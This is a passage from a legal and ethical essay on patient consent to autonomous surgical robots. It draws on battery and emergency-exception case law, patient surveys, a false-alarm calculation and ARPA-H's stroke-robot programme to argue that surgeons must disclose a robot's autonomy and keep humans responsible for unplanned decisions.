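New Jersey's courts later limited what a patient can claim when a surgeon breaks a promise about who will take part. Walter Starozytnyk resisted a spinal fusion for months. He said he agreed only because his surgeon, Steven Reich, promised that a particular vascular surgeon would do the vascular part, but a different surgeon did it. In *Walter Starozytnyk et al. v. Dr. Steven M. Reich* (2005), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey held that Reich had not committed battery, because he had permission to operate and did operate. The court left open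 whether the assisting surgeons had committed battery, since Starozytnyk had dropped his claims against them. His other claims against Reich failed because he could not link any injury to the substitution.

This is a problem for the argument when a robot does only part of the work. Suppose the surgeon frees the two tubes by hand and an undisclosed robot clips and cuts them. The surgeon is in Reich's position, and the substitute is a machine that nobody can sue. The patient's better reply is that the surgeon deliberately caused a kind of touching she had not permitted, whatever we call the robot. Arguing that the surgeon touched her by means of the robot would make it sound like the surgeon's instrument, as the other side claims it is. No court appears to have decided the point.

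### Instrument or operator

Most writing on surgical robots treats them as tools. Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, reviewed 66 publications and found two views of the robots. One view is that a robot is an instrument that extends the surgeon's hands and raises few ethical questions beyond those of ordinary surgery. The other is that it is a mediator or a "new player" that changes the interaction between surgeon and patient. Even a robot under a surgeon's control may filter out tremor or restrict where the instruments can go.

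The reviewers think the instrument view may suit machines with little autonomy but becomes inadequate as machines do more. They excluded papers that dealt only with hypothetical systems, so this is their argument about the future rather than a finding about autonomous robots. They also think the two views suit different purposes, so the question here is which one suits consent.

Whether a device is an instrument or the operator depends more on whether a surgeon chose the action than on how much the device does by itself. A surgical stapler can fire a whole row of staples at one squeeze, but nobody thinks of it as the operator. When a robot mills bone to a plan that the surgeon has approved, the surgeon has chosen the cuts, and "instrument" is a fair description. A Level 4 robot chooses where the clip goes, and the surgeon may find out only when the arm moves. The judges in *Perna* wrote of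 a patient's decision about their body and "who may cut it open and invade it with hands and instruments". That describes a person who decides what to do and uses instruments to do it, which is hard to reconcile with a surgeon who decided only to switch the machine on.

The best objection is that a robot can't be an operator in the relevant sense because a patient can't give it permission. It has no duties, and she can't trust it as she would a doctor. The surgeon must still be the operator, since nobody else could be.

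This objection does weaken the second premise as stated, since *Perna* concerned human surgeons. But it doesn't show that the patient agreed to what happened. The court explained the right to choose a surgeon by the trust involved in putting one's life in the hands of a known doctor. If the patient was relying on her surgeon's judgement, it matters to her that a machine replaced it, and it matters just as much even if the machine cannot owe her a duty. The argument therefore doesn't require a robot to count as an operator, only that the surgeon's judgement was part of what the patient agreed to. This is usually true of a patient who has heard nothing about the robot's autonomy.

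### A non-doctor at the table

A case from Oklahoma offers another route to the same result. Dr Mary Kirk performed a hysterectomy on Dana Hurley with help from Art Bowen, a surgical assistant who was not a doctor. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the consent form's section for naming anyone who would perform "significant surgical tasks" was blank. Hurley suffered an injury to a ureter, one of the tubes that carry urine from the kidneys, and the parties disputed who had caused it and how much of the operation Bowen had done. The defence applied the instrument view to Bowen. According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, it argued that he had merely "extended physician's hands".

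In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma held that a doctor must obtain the patient's informed consent before using a non-doctor to perform significant portions of the surgery. The court based its decision on the duty to inform patients, not on battery, so it did not have to decide whose hands counted as the doctor's. A robot is also a non-doctor, and a Level 4 robot performs "significant portions" of an operation, however that phrase is read.

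The parallel is weak in one respect, because the court described the problem as exposing the patient to a "heightened risk of injury". If a manufacturer had good evidence that its robot injured fewer patients than surgeons do, a hospital could argue that this reason for disclosure no longer applied. The hospital would still have to address *Perna*, where the patient's right to choose did not depend on the substitute being a worse surgeon.

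How surgeons describe an autonomous robot could affect what they tell patients about it. Zahra, Paramasivan and colleagues (2020), in *Discussing surgical innovation with patients*, interviewed 26 surgeons and 16 people who oversee new procedures in English hospitals. The interviewees generally agreed that patients should hear about innovations, but some made exceptions. One surgeon saw no need to mention a new instrument unless he was testing it. Another did not explain his modifications to an operation because he thought them too technical for patients. A surgeon who thinks of an autonomous robot as a new instrument could easily fail to mention it.

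*Humanization of Surgical Care in the Robotic Age* recommends that patients understand robots as surgeon-controlled instruments, not autonomous agents. That is correct for the da Vinci, but a surgeon who repeated it before using a Level 4 robot would misinform the patient about who makes the decisions.

### What patients would accept

The most direct evidence on patients' views comes from *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026). Between April and July 2025, the researchers interviewed 50 recent surgical patients at Vanderbilt University's hospital in Tennessee. Of these, 23 knew that a robot had assisted in their surgery, and another eight did not know whether one had. The video interviews usually lasted 45 minutes to an hour and combined open questions with ratings on five-point scales.

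Overall, 56 percent of respondents were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, in which the robot performs some actions without the surgeon's control. Fewer were that willing when the question specified that the robot would control the instruments: 43 percent according to the results section and 46 percent according to the abstract, a difference of one or two people. Only 14 percent were that willing to let the robot control decisions that could leave them disabled. Many patients who accept a robot in general therefore do not accept it for everything it might do.

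The researchers also asked about "changes in plans like halting the procedure", which comes closest to the subject here, but that wording combines halting with adopting a new plan. A sensible patient could welcome a robot that halts, and so does less than they agreed to, but refuse one that adopts a new plan and may do more. The other results suggest that few patients would want the robot to change the plan. When patients rated how much control they wanted the robot to have, the researchers picked out only two areas where about a third favoured a high level: handling instruments (38 percent) and, more surprisingly, considering the patient's preferences (32 percent). Nearly all the patients wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over everything, and in their answers to the open questions they expected the surgeon to adapt to whatever came up during the operation.

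Patients also said what they would need to know before deciding. These are some of the 18 topics on the researchers' list.

| Information | Patients who wanted it |
|---|---|
| What the robot's part in the operation will be | 98% |
| How likely unforeseen complications are | 88% |
| The surgical team's experience with robots | 86% |
| What kind of control the robot will have | 78% |
| The robot's level of autonomy | 74% |
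| How the surgeon will fix a failure of the robot | 74% |
| Alternatives to the robot | 74% |
| How many times this robot has performed the operation | 70% |

Several patients compared the robot to a trainee. They thought a surgeon should disclose either one, so the patient knows who or what is operating, and with how much experience. One man wanted patients to know "if a choice is being taken out of a human's hands". None of the 18 topics covered what the robot would do if it found something unexpected, so we can't tell from the study how many patients would have asked about it.

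These percentages are rough. Wu and colleagues report a participation rate of 9.7 percent (50 out of the 572 patients they contacted would be 8.7), and people who agree to an hour's interview about robots may be unusually interested in them. Even a random sample of 50 would leave the true figure for overall willingness between about 42 and 69 percent. The interviewers also began by describing some benefits of semi-autonomous surgery, which probably made patients more favourable. The 14 percent is more striking because this should have raised it.

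A survey of spine patients in Los Angeles suggests that many people already think robots can do much of an operation. Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail (2026), in *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, questioned 116 patients, 101 at a first consultation and 15 who had already had robot-assisted surgery. Asked "How much of the surgery do you think can be performed by the robot?", 60 patients answered "most" and 20 answered "all", a total of 69 percent. Current spine robots mainly help the surgeon plan the operation and line up screws.

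The result is hard to interpret because, as Watkins and colleagues acknowledge, "performed" could mean giving physical help or making independent decisions. The word "can" is also ambiguous, since a patient might believe that a robot somewhere could do a whole operation without expecting one to do hers. The researchers did not test whether patients understood the question. Still, three of the 15 patients who had had robot-assisted surgery were unsure whether a robot had taken part, so it would be unwise to assume that patients know what they have agreed to.

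### From preferences to consent

Neither study can establish that any particular patient has consented. If 56 percent of patients would accept a robot, the next patient may be among the 44 percent who are less willing, and the others can't consent for her. The low figure for disabling decisions would not invalidate the consent of someone who understood the risk and accepted it. A spine patient who guesses that the robot will do everything hasn't consented to that either, because nobody has asked her to.

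Surveys are more useful for working out what surgeons must disclose. Where the law requires surgeons to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, a surgeon would struggle to dismiss a robot's autonomy as a technical detail, since 49 of 50 patients wanted to know how the robot would be used.

The Vanderbilt figures are also relevant to what to assume when a patient has said nothing. In *Kennedy v. Parrott*, the North Carolina court read a patient's silence as general consent, partly because it thought this matched what both sides understood. A similar presumption in favour of a robot's decisions would need some reason to think that most patients would accept them. The figures suggest that most would not, and they would have to be badly wrong for the presumption to be justified on this ground.

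A patient who sues over poor disclosure in New Jersey must show, among other things, that a reasonable person would have refused the operation if properly informed. A hospital could use the Los Angeles survey to argue that most people would have gone ahead, since 73 percent had no preference between robotic and non-robotic surgery if the operations were otherwise identical and they trusted both surgeons. But respondents were answering a question about robotic surgery in general, not about letting a robot make decisions. Assuming that the operations were otherwise identical also excludes the differences that might worry a patient facing an autonomous robot.

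### What the surgeon should disclose

In *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?* (2023), the doctors Chappell and Teven discuss an imagined patient, Ms A, who knows that her surgeon will be in the room throughout but is uneasy that a machine will be operating at certain points. They conclude that the surgeon must explain when the automated parts occur and what the surgeon will be doing during them. The term "robot-assisted" on a consent form explains neither. For a gallbladder operation, the surgeon could say that the robot will find, clip and cut the two tubes and free the gallbladder from the liver, and that it will choose each movement itself.

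The patient should also hear who can stop the robot, where that person will be, and whether they can finish the operation by hand. All the Vanderbilt patients expected the surgeon to be physically present, so a surgeon who plans to supervise from another building must tell the patient. This part of the disclosure may also limit the consent. In *Perna*, the court cited a Virginia case, *Pugsley v. Privette*, in which a patient had agreed to surgery on condition that a second doctor would be there. The first doctor operated without the second, and the patient could claim battery even though the operation was not negligent. A patient who accepts a robot because her surgeon has promised to watch it has arguably set a similar condition. If the surgeon leaves to start another case, the robot may be operating without the patient's consent.

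Surgeons are most likely to leave out what the robot does when the plan changes. The woman with gallstones was told that a robot would operate and that her surgeon could overrule it. That is enough for the planned operation, but it doesn't tell her whether the robot will stop and wait if it finds her gallbladder stuck to the bowel, or start cutting the two apart while the surgeon watches. She might accept the first and refuse the second. Without that information, her consent to a robot operator covers the robot's choices within the planned operation, and there is no good reason to extend it to choices about changing the operation.

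Chappell and Teven point out that even programmers cannot fully follow how an autonomous surgical system reaches its decisions, and they want the surgeon to disclose that too. A surgeon who can't explain why a network picks one action over another can still find out which actions it can take, so it seems fair to ask surgeons to explain those. A patient could understand in a minute that a robot like SRT-H can clip and cut but can't remove anything. If nobody can say what a machine is able to do once the plan changes, the patient can't give informed consent to what it does then.

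The patient also needs to know the alternatives. Zahra and colleagues mention an inquest into the death of the first patient in the UK to have robot-assisted heart surgery. It found that he had not been fully informed of how the risks compared with those of conventional surgery. An autonomous robot adds a further choice, because the surgeon might be able to use the same machine with its autonomy switched off. Chappell and Teven argue that if a patient understands the options and still wants the older method, the surgeon should respect that even when the automated one has better results, and should refer her to a colleague if necessary. Some of the Vanderbilt patients feared that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to operate without them. A surgeon who has lost that skill must tell the patient, because it affects whether she can have the operation done by hand and what will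 happen if the robot stops halfway.

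## Emergencies, and whether a robot may declare one

Suppose the woman with gallstones starts to bleed heavily, and the robot cannot stop it through the small cuts. Her consent form lets the surgical team open her abdomen, but it probably doesn't let a robot make that decision. A hospital defending the robot would most likely invoke the emergency exception, because that permission doesn't depend on the form.

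Many emergencies don't require an exception to the patient's consent. If the cystic artery bleeds during gallbladder removal, clipping it is part of the operation, so she has already agreed to it. The exception matters when she has not agreed to the step that would save her, or when the robot makes a decision that she left to a human.

### The conditions of the exception

American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. Section 892D, part of which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quoted in *Shine v. Vega* (1999), sets two conditions for acting without consent. First, an emergency must make it "necessary or apparently necessary" to act to prevent harm before anyone can ask the patient or a person entitled to decide for her. Second, the person acting must have no reason to believe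 that she would refuse. The word "apparently" protects a doctor who reasonably but wrongly believes that there is an emergency.

Under *Shine*, danger to life alone does not allow a doctor to treat a patient without consent. Catherine Shine, 29, went to Massachusetts General Hospital in 1990 with a severe asthma attack. She objected to having a breathing tube put into her windpipe and ran for the exit with her sister. A doctor and a security guard caught her. Jose Vega, the emergency doctor, ordered restraints, and about 45 minutes later the staff began inserting the tube. The trial judge told the jury that Vega needed nobody's consent if her life was in danger. The higher court ordered a new trial because the emergency exception to consent applies only if the patient cannot decide and there is no time to get a relative's consent. It also required the doctor and the hospital to prove that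 the exception applied. The court drew on an earlier decision, *Canterbury v. Spence*, under which the harm from not treating must be imminent and outweigh the harm threatened by the treatment.

The leading English case, *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* (1989), usually called *Re F*, involved no emergency. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, had to decide whether doctors could sterilise a 36-year-old woman whose mental disability left her unable to consent. It held that they could if the operation was in her best interests. Lord Goff based this on a principle of necessity, which requires that there be a need to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the patient, and that the action be one a reasonable person would take in the patient's best interests. He said that emergencies often create such a need but are not required for it.

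Lord Goff added that nobody may intervene against the patient's known wishes, or when a more appropriate person is available and willing to act. He also said that a surgeon who operates on someone unconscious after an accident should do no more than the patient reasonably needs before waking. He left open how this applies when a surgeon discovers a new condition during an operation.

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* now governs most of these cases. Section 5 protects a person ("D") who treats a patient without her consent. D must first take reasonable steps to find out whether she lacks capacity, and must reasonably believe that she lacks it and that the treatment is in her best interests. D remains liable for negligence, and a valid advance refusal still binds. The section doesn't mention emergencies, but the Act also requires D to consider whether the patient is likely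 to regain capacity, and when. A patient under anaesthetic will usually regain it within hours, so treatment that can safely wait will seldom be protected.

### *Marshall v. Curry* and the two justifications

A Canadian court had already dealt with the situation that Lord Goff left open. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a Nova Scotia man's hernia found that the left testicle was badly diseased and removed it. The patient, who had consented only to the hernia repair, sued, and the court dismissed his claim. According to *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency*, a short legal summary, neither side had anticipated the condition, and the surgeon had to remove the testicle to treat the hernia. He was also protecting the patient's health and possibly his life.

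Chief Justice Chisholm reasoned that in a great emergency that nobody could have anticipated, a surgeon has a duty to save the patient's life or health, and should not be liable for honestly carrying it out. He based his decision on this duty rather than on consent, because he thought it would be a fiction to say that the patient had impliedly agreed to the removal.

A doctor can justify emergency treatment either by presumed consent, because the patient would have agreed, or by necessity, because the patient needed it and the response was reasonable. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal called necessity the more accurate explanation, but added that both assume a reasonable person would want emergency help. The American Law Institute's newer summary of the law falls somewhere between the two. Its draft contents, set out in The ALI Adviser's *Torts*, place the emergency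 doctrine in the chapter on consent, but in a separate section from presumed consent. Simons, the summary's lead drafter, argues in *Restatement of the Law, Torts* that if conduct should be lawful even when the other person objects, courts should name a defence such as necessity rather than invent consent.

In most emergencies it makes no difference whether necessity or presumed consent justifies treatment, since a patient who is bleeding to death needs help and would agree to it. But suppose a surgeon repairing a hernia notices an ugly, harmless mole beside the incision and could remove it in a minute. Nearly every patient might be glad, which gives some support for presuming consent, but the removal isn't necessary. The textbook by Prosser and Keeton, which the Ontario Court of Appeal quoted, would rule out the removal by requiring both that delay would risk death or serious injury and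 that the patient would probably consent.

Necessity, by contrast, is the stronger justification when treatment is urgent but possibly unwelcome. Suppose the bowel tears, and the surgeon can save our patient only by creating a stoma, an opening in the abdomen that drains into a bag. She once said that she dreaded having one, but she never refused it. Presumed consent is doubtful because her remark is some evidence that she might have said no. Necessity is easier to defend, since a reasonable person acting in her best interests would probably save her life. If she had clearly refused a stoma, neither justification would allow it.

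The same difference applies when a robot acts. Presumed consent depends on whether the patient would have agreed to a robot taking this step. Few of the Vanderbilt patients were keen to let a robot control decisions that could leave them disabled, but nobody asked them about a robot acting because no surgeon could. A patient who would reject the robot's judgement while her surgeon stands beside it might well prefer it to bleeding to death. Necessity depends less on her feelings about machines, unless they amount to a refusal, and more on whether the step was reasonable and whether anyone better placed could have taken it. Both justifications count against the robot acting alone if the surgeon is at the table, but necessity offers a better defence of the robot if nobody can reach the patient in time.

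### The argument from need

According to that argument, a robot that can provide the treatment a patient needs may act, just as a surgeon may, because the exception rests on her need for treatment, which is the same whoever acts.

*Re F* supports this argument. Lord Goff held that "it is the necessity itself which provides the justification", and he did not confine it to doctors. In his example of a railway accident, it covers the passengers and bystanders who rush to help as well as the surgeon who amputates a limb to free someone from the wreckage. According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a range of people are likewise expected to perform the acts that section 5 protects. A fully automatic defibrillator even seems to do what the argument describes, and few people would call its shock battery. It reads the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and, if it detects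 a rhythm that a shock could correct, delivers the shock without anyone pressing a button.

The patient's need explains why someone may act without consent, but the person acting must also have reasonably judged that the need exists. If the surgeon in *Marshall* had removed the testicle on the toss of a coin, without examining it, and it had turned out to be diseased, the patient would still have needed the operation. But the surgeon would have had no reasonable belief that the patient needed it, so section 5 would not protect him, and a reasonable person would not have acted as he did.

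The legal texts describe people making this judgement. Lord Brandon, another of the judges in *Re F*, said that when a patient cannot decide about treatment, other people "with the appropriate qualifications" should decide for her. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* defines life-sustaining treatment as treatment that is necessary "in the view of a person providing health care". Hawaii's emergency exception, as reproduced by the medical news publisher MDedge, applies to treatment by "a health care provider". A court would therefore have to extend the exception to cover a robot's decision. The wording isn't decisive, though, because the drafters were probably not thinking of robots and a legislature could change it.

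The texts depend on the person being accountable, though they do not say so explicitly. D can still face a negligence claim, and in *Shine* the doctor and the hospital had to justify what they did. A passer-by who drags a stranger off the road can later be asked why he thought a car was coming. A robot's records may provide useful evidence of what its camera recorded and how it scored each action, but a court cannot hold the robot responsible. Someone else has to answer for the decision, which requires that person to have made a decision themselves.

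The defibrillator is a weak precedent for letting a robot declare an emergency. A person has already declared one by finding the patient unresponsive and attaching the pads, and the machine then decides only whether to give a shock. A surgical robot that decides to open an abdomen has to work out what is wrong, whether treatment can wait, and which of several operations would help.

A defender might reply, as with extension clauses, that the human judgement came earlier, when the hospital chose the robot. In English statutes "person" normally includes organisations, so perhaps the hospital could be D. But section 5 requires a belief about this patient at the time of the act, and the robot's general record can't supply that belief.

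Planned surgery poses a more serious problem, because the emergency exception exists for cases where nobody had a chance to ask the patient. If engineers have programmed a robot to open the abdomen when bleeding passes a certain rate, the hospital had weeks to ask her for contingency consent. A court might still excuse the hospital if she would otherwise have died, but the hospital should not plan to rely on that. The exception is most useful for events that nobody foresaw, which are also the events for which the robot's test results are least informative.

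### When most alarms are false

A belief that there is an emergency is only as reasonable as the evidence for it. For a robot, the evidence might be an alarm from a detector, which can be weak evidence.

Suppose that in 10,000 operations, 50 patients have a true emergency that calls for a departure from the plan. The robot's emergency detector catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,950 patients. It raises about 47 true alarms and 199 false ones, so only about one alarm in five is real. Emergencies are so rare that even a small error rate among the other patients produces most of the alarms. For an alarm to be more likely true than false, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 percent to less than half a percent without missing more emergencies.

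Suppose a surgeon checks each alarm before the robot acts. A careful surgeon recognises 95 percent of the real emergencies and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the false alarms. A trusting surgeon recognises as many emergencies but accepts half of the false alarms because the robot seems confident.

| Who decides | Emergencies acted on | Emergencies missed | Needless departures | Share of departures that were needed |
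|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot, on every alarm | 47 | 3 | 199 | 19% |
| A careful surgeon | 45 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| A trusting surgeon | 45 | 5 | 100 | 31% |

The careful surgeon spares 189 patients a needless departure and misses about two more emergencies. Most of that benefit depends on the surgeon forming an opinion independently of the detector. If smoke in the abdomen has confused the detector, a surgeon looking at the same camera picture may make the same mistake, so it would help to check something else, such as the blood pressure on the anaesthetist's monitor. Surgeons can also err in the other direction, because after enough false alarms they may start dismissing every alarm.

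In a severe bleed, the patient loses blood while the robot waits for a surgeon to check. An adult has about five litres of blood. If a patient is losing half a litre a minute and a surgeon at the table needs 15 seconds to look and decide, she loses about an eighth of a litre, which she can easily survive. If the surgeon takes two minutes to arrive from another room, she loses a litre, a fifth of her blood. After five minutes she has lost half of it and may be dying. The case for letting the robot act alone is therefore strongest when the supervising surgeon is far away, but a hospital can usually avoid that by keeping the surgeon close.

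Whether the robot should wait also depends on what it proposes to do. In the example, letting it act at once helps about 45 patients sooner but subjects 189 others to a needless intervention, or roughly four for each one helped. If the action is opening the abdomen, those four get a large wound and a longer recovery for nothing, which is hard to justify by saving 15 seconds. If the action is pressing a pad against the place that seems to be bleeding, a false alarm does almost no harm, so a one-in-five chance of an emergency can be reason enough to act.

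The robot should sound the alarm, try to keep the situation stable with steps that are easy to undo, and leave any larger step to the surgeon. This fits the limits in *Re F*, because the surgeon is a more appropriate person who is available and willing to act. Lord Goff's rule that a surgeon should do no more than the patient needs before she wakes suggests, by analogy, that a robot should do no more than she needs before the surgeon takes over. An uncertain alarm may also justify a closer look. LSU Law Center's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply* describes *Miller v. Rhode Island Hospital* as support for using the exception to find out whether a patient needs emergency care.

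The law of damages may push manufacturers towards detectors that raise too many alarms. In a discussion of children whose parents cannot be reached, LSU Law Center says that failing to treat a child who had an emergency is much more likely to lead to liability than treating one who turns out not to have had one, because juries are usually unwilling to award damages for beneficial care given in good faith. A manufacturer that reasons this way will want to miss as few emergencies as possible. If it adjusts the detector to catch 99 percent of them, and the false-alarm rate rises to 5 percent, the detector finds two more emergencies and raises about 300 more false alarms.

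Courts have had good reason to be lenient with surgeons. In *Barnett v. Bachrach*, a court in Washington, DC, upheld a surgeon's fee for an appendix he had removed without express permission. It did not want surgeons to become "litigation-conscious instead of duty-conscious" as they stood over unconscious patients. That reason hardly applies to a company setting an alarm threshold, which it can do months before any operation and with legal advice. Needlessly opening an abdomen also does not benefit the patient, so a jury might be less forgiving than it would be of a doctor who gave a child an unnecessary but helpful treatment.

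### Stroke, where there may be no surgeon to ask

In the cases so far, the patient could discuss the risks beforehand and a surgeon was nearby. A stroke patient may have neither advantage, and the US agency ARPA-H is funding robots to treat these patients. In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. A specialist can remove it by thrombectomy, passing a thin tube through the blood vessels to the clot and pulling or sucking it out. ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics* estimates that 335,000 Americans a year are eligible for the procedure but only 12 percent, about 40,000, get it. More than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can perform it.

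In August 2026 ARPA-H announced awards of up to $175.3 million over five years. Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Magnendo and the University of California, San Diego, will each develop a robot that steers through blood vessels. Magnendo's uses a magnet to guide a wire, while San Diego's is a soft robot that "grows" along the artery. Kitware will build a simulator to test all four. Stanford and Berkeley are working on much smaller devices, including a magnetic one that would break up and extract clots by itself. The stated aim is for robots to perform entire procedures "without direct human input" at the nearest hospital.

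The programme's milestones are more modest. The teams must demonstrate autonomous capabilities on a laboratory bench or in a biological model after 24 months, and fully autonomous procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months. The programme could therefore meet all its targets without treating a living patient, so the legal questions about treating one are probably some years away.

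Human specialists who perform thrombectomy already treat patients who can't decide whether to consent, because a stroke can take away consciousness, speech or understanding. *MR CLEAN-NO IV*, the protocol of a Dutch trial, cites a registry in which researchers judged afterwards that 80 to 96 percent of patients eligible for thrombectomy had lacked the capacity to decide about joining a trial. The share is lower among stroke patients in general. In *Which factors influence the resort to surrogate consent in stroke trials*, a study of 395 stroke patients, 42 percent gave their own consent to take part. Their strokes were much milder than the others', and 19 percent of them had trouble with language, compared with 52 percent of those who needed someone else to consent.

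Doctors ask the patient for consent if she is able to decide, and if she isn't, an American doctor normally turns to a surrogate, a person entitled to decide for her, often a relative. When no surrogate is available, the American Academy of Neurology's 2022 position accepts presumed consent for proven treatments, including thrombectomy. *Clinical equipoise and ethical challenges in expanding endovascular stroke thrombectomy practice* (Wadhwa, McNeil and colleagues, 2026) describes this position as consistent with ordinary emergency care. In England a relative can't consent for an adult unless the patient or a court has granted that power, so doctors generally consult the family if there is time and then act in the patient's best interests.

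Practice varies more than these rules suggest. *Analysis of Thrombolysis Process for Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports that doctors in Nova Scotia disagreed about consent for clot-dissolving drugs, the other main emergency treatment for stroke. Some wanted a full discussion, some used a checklist, and some thought no consent was required. They agreed that any consent process slows treatment, and relatives can be hard to find at some times of day. Zonjee, Slenders and colleagues (2021), in *Practice variation in the informed consent procedure for thrombolysis*, surveyed Dutch neurologists about consent for the same drugs because little was known about their practice.

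Some evidence suggests that the public shares the presumption. In the survey *Preference and Values of Stroke Interventions, Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, most respondents favoured giving effective, urgent stroke treatment, including thrombectomy, without consent. They were warier of aggressive surgery such as removing part of the skull. Willingness evidently depends on the treatment, so it would be risky to assume that people who accept thrombectomy from a specialist would also accept it from an autonomous robot.

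The argument from need is much stronger here than in the gallbladder operation. Nobody could have asked the patient beforehand, and a small hospital has no specialist for the robot to displace. Transferring her is also risky. According to the Dutch protocol, each hour of delay raises the risk of disability by an estimated 6 to 7 percentage points. If a transfer takes two hours longer than using the robot, and the risk rises steadily, the robot would still be the better choice even if it left patients disabled up to about 12 percentage points more often than a specialist would.

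A doctor in the local emergency department can declare the emergency, so the robot does not have to. Even a doctor who cannot perform a thrombectomy can establish that the patient is having a stroke, that she cannot decide for herself, that no relative is reachable, and that the robot offers her a better chance than transfer by ambulance. That is a reasonable judgement by an accountable person, and doctors already make similar ones when they send patients to specialists.

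The word "proven" is a bigger obstacle, because the trials that established thrombectomy tested human operators and don't show that a robot can do it safely. The first autonomous procedures in patients would be research, which the neurologists' presumption about proven treatments doesn't cover. Stroke researchers sometimes use deferred consent instead, enrolling patients at once and asking them or their families afterwards. Wadhwa and colleagues note that this lets trials include the sickest patients, but it can also enrol people who would have said no. That risk would be greater in a trial of autonomous robots if, as the Vanderbilt interviews suggest, many patients are reluctant to let a machine make serious decisions.

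Even with a proven robot, the local doctor's judgement would have limits. The robot might tear an artery in the brain halfway through and have to choose between several ways of stopping the bleeding. The patient has agreed to nothing, so everything the robot does has to be justified by necessity, and the doctor beside it may lack the training to tell a good choice from a bad one. Unless a specialist elsewhere can take over, the only informed human judgement is the one made before the procedure began. A doctor who makes it therefore needs to know how often the robot removes the clot, what it does when something goes wrong, and how often that has worked.

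## Unexpected findings that can wait

Many unexpected findings in surgery are far less urgent than a stroke. Researchers in New Zealand asked surgeons for examples from their own specialties. The 169 they collected included gallstones, abnormal appendixes and cancers, and none needed immediate treatment.

The emergency exception doesn't cover findings like these, because there is time to wake the patient and ask her. But she is already asleep with instruments inside her, so treating the finding now could spare her a second operation. Surgeons have long been tempted to go ahead for this reason, and engineers could easily build the same reasoning into a robot.

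### Sterilised during a caesarean

In 1949, a Canadian court had to distinguish necessary surgery from convenient surgery. *Murray v McMurchy*, a short case note from Case Judgments, describes a woman in British Columbia who had a caesarean section after a long labour in which forceps had failed. During the operation, her doctor saw several fibroids, which are usually benign growths, in her womb. He thought another pregnancy might endanger her health, so he sterilised her by tying her fallopian tubes, without having asked her.

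She sued for battery and won. The Supreme Court of India's *Samira Kohli v. Dr. Prabha Manchanda & Anr* (2008) summarises why. Nothing threatened the woman's life or health at that moment, and the doctor could reasonably have postponed the sterilisation until she was able to decide. (In *Marshall v. Curry*, by contrast, the surgeon thought the testicle was gangrenous.) The convenience of operating while she was already under anaesthetic was no defence. The doctor may well have been right about the danger, but it would arise only if she became pregnant again, so she had time to choose sterilisation, use contraception or accept the risk.

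In the Indian case, a 44-year-old woman went to a clinic for a keyhole examination under anaesthetic. While she was unconscious, the doctor's assistant obtained her mother's consent to a hysterectomy, and the doctor removed her womb, ovaries and fallopian tubes. The doctor argued that her disease, endometriosis, might otherwise have spread and damaged her bowel and bladder. The court held that a surgeon may not remove an organ without consent merely because this is beneficial or likely to prevent future danger. Waiting until the patient wakes must be "unreasonable (as contrasted from being merely inconvenient)". The judges accepted that a patient might have agreed if asked, and that a single operation could save her pain and money, but they considered both points irrelevant.

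This is stricter than *Kennedy v. Parrott*, where the court counted the existing incision in the surgeon's favour. But that surgeon only punctured some cysts, while the Canadian and Indian patients lost the ability to have children. Convenience is a weak reason for any extra surgery, especially when it causes a permanent loss.

### Four questions and three deciders

*Informed Consent and the Intraoperative Consult* gives guidance for surgeons who unexpectedly need a colleague's help while the patient is asleep and have to decide on the spot. Rawlings and Shadduck wrote it with the Ethics Committee of SAGES, an American society for surgeons who do keyhole and endoscopic work. The paper does not mention robots.

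The guidance lists four questions for deciding whether to proceed. The first is whether the next step fits the original goal of the operation. If it does, the patient has already consented, and only the second surgeon is new. The second is whether the step is necessary to save life or limb. The third is whether it poses minimal risk. If it is much more dangerous than the planned operation and nobody discussed it with the patient, stopping may be wiser. The fourth is whether leaving the problem for a later operation would be riskier than dealing with it now.

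Rawlings and Shadduck do not say how to combine the answers, and some of them can mislead if taken alone. The first question has no clear answer for a stone in the main bile duct, because removing it fits the goal of the operation but not the procedure. Low risk also does not by itself give the surgeon permission. The fourth question is the most useful for findings that can wait, because a condition may do serious damage within weeks without immediately threatening the patient's life. That question would not have helped the doctor in *Murray*, because waiting a few days would have put his patient in no more danger.

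Rawlings and Shadduck name three people who could decide what to do. In an urgent case, the surgeon acts as the patient's surrogate. If there is time, the surgeon can speak to her representative, in person or by phone. If the finding can safely wait, the surgeon can stop, let her wake and ask her. They acknowledge that some patients will complain that the surgeon should have carried on, but say this should not deter the surgeon from stopping.

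Asking the representative is a less reliable compromise than it seems. In *Change of Plan*, a lecture to surgeons in Detroit, Rosen (2025) cites a study in which 14 percent of patients had appointed a healthcare proxy who was not the person listed as their emergency contact or present at the surgery. Rosen also cites an analysis of end-of-life decisions in which surrogates correctly predicted the patient's wishes only about two-thirds of the time. Those patients had terminal cancer, so the figure may not apply to gallbladder surgery, but their families probably had more reason to discuss their wishes than the family of a woman with gallstones.

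Langerman, Siegler and Angelos discussed the broader problem of unplanned additional procedures on anaesthetised patients in a 2016 article, which Rawlings and Shadduck cite. Its references, listed in IntraMed's *Toma de decisión intraoperatoria*, include research on how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices and on how to elicit patients' values before treatment. The latter research is more promising for a robot, because someone could record the patient's values while she can still explain them.

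### What a robot could answer from data

Rosen also offers four questions, adapted from earlier literature. Is there an emergency? Would waking the patient provide more information? Does the surgeon understand her values? Is the decision so life-altering that she must make it herself? The table combines these with the SAGES questions and applies them to a robot.

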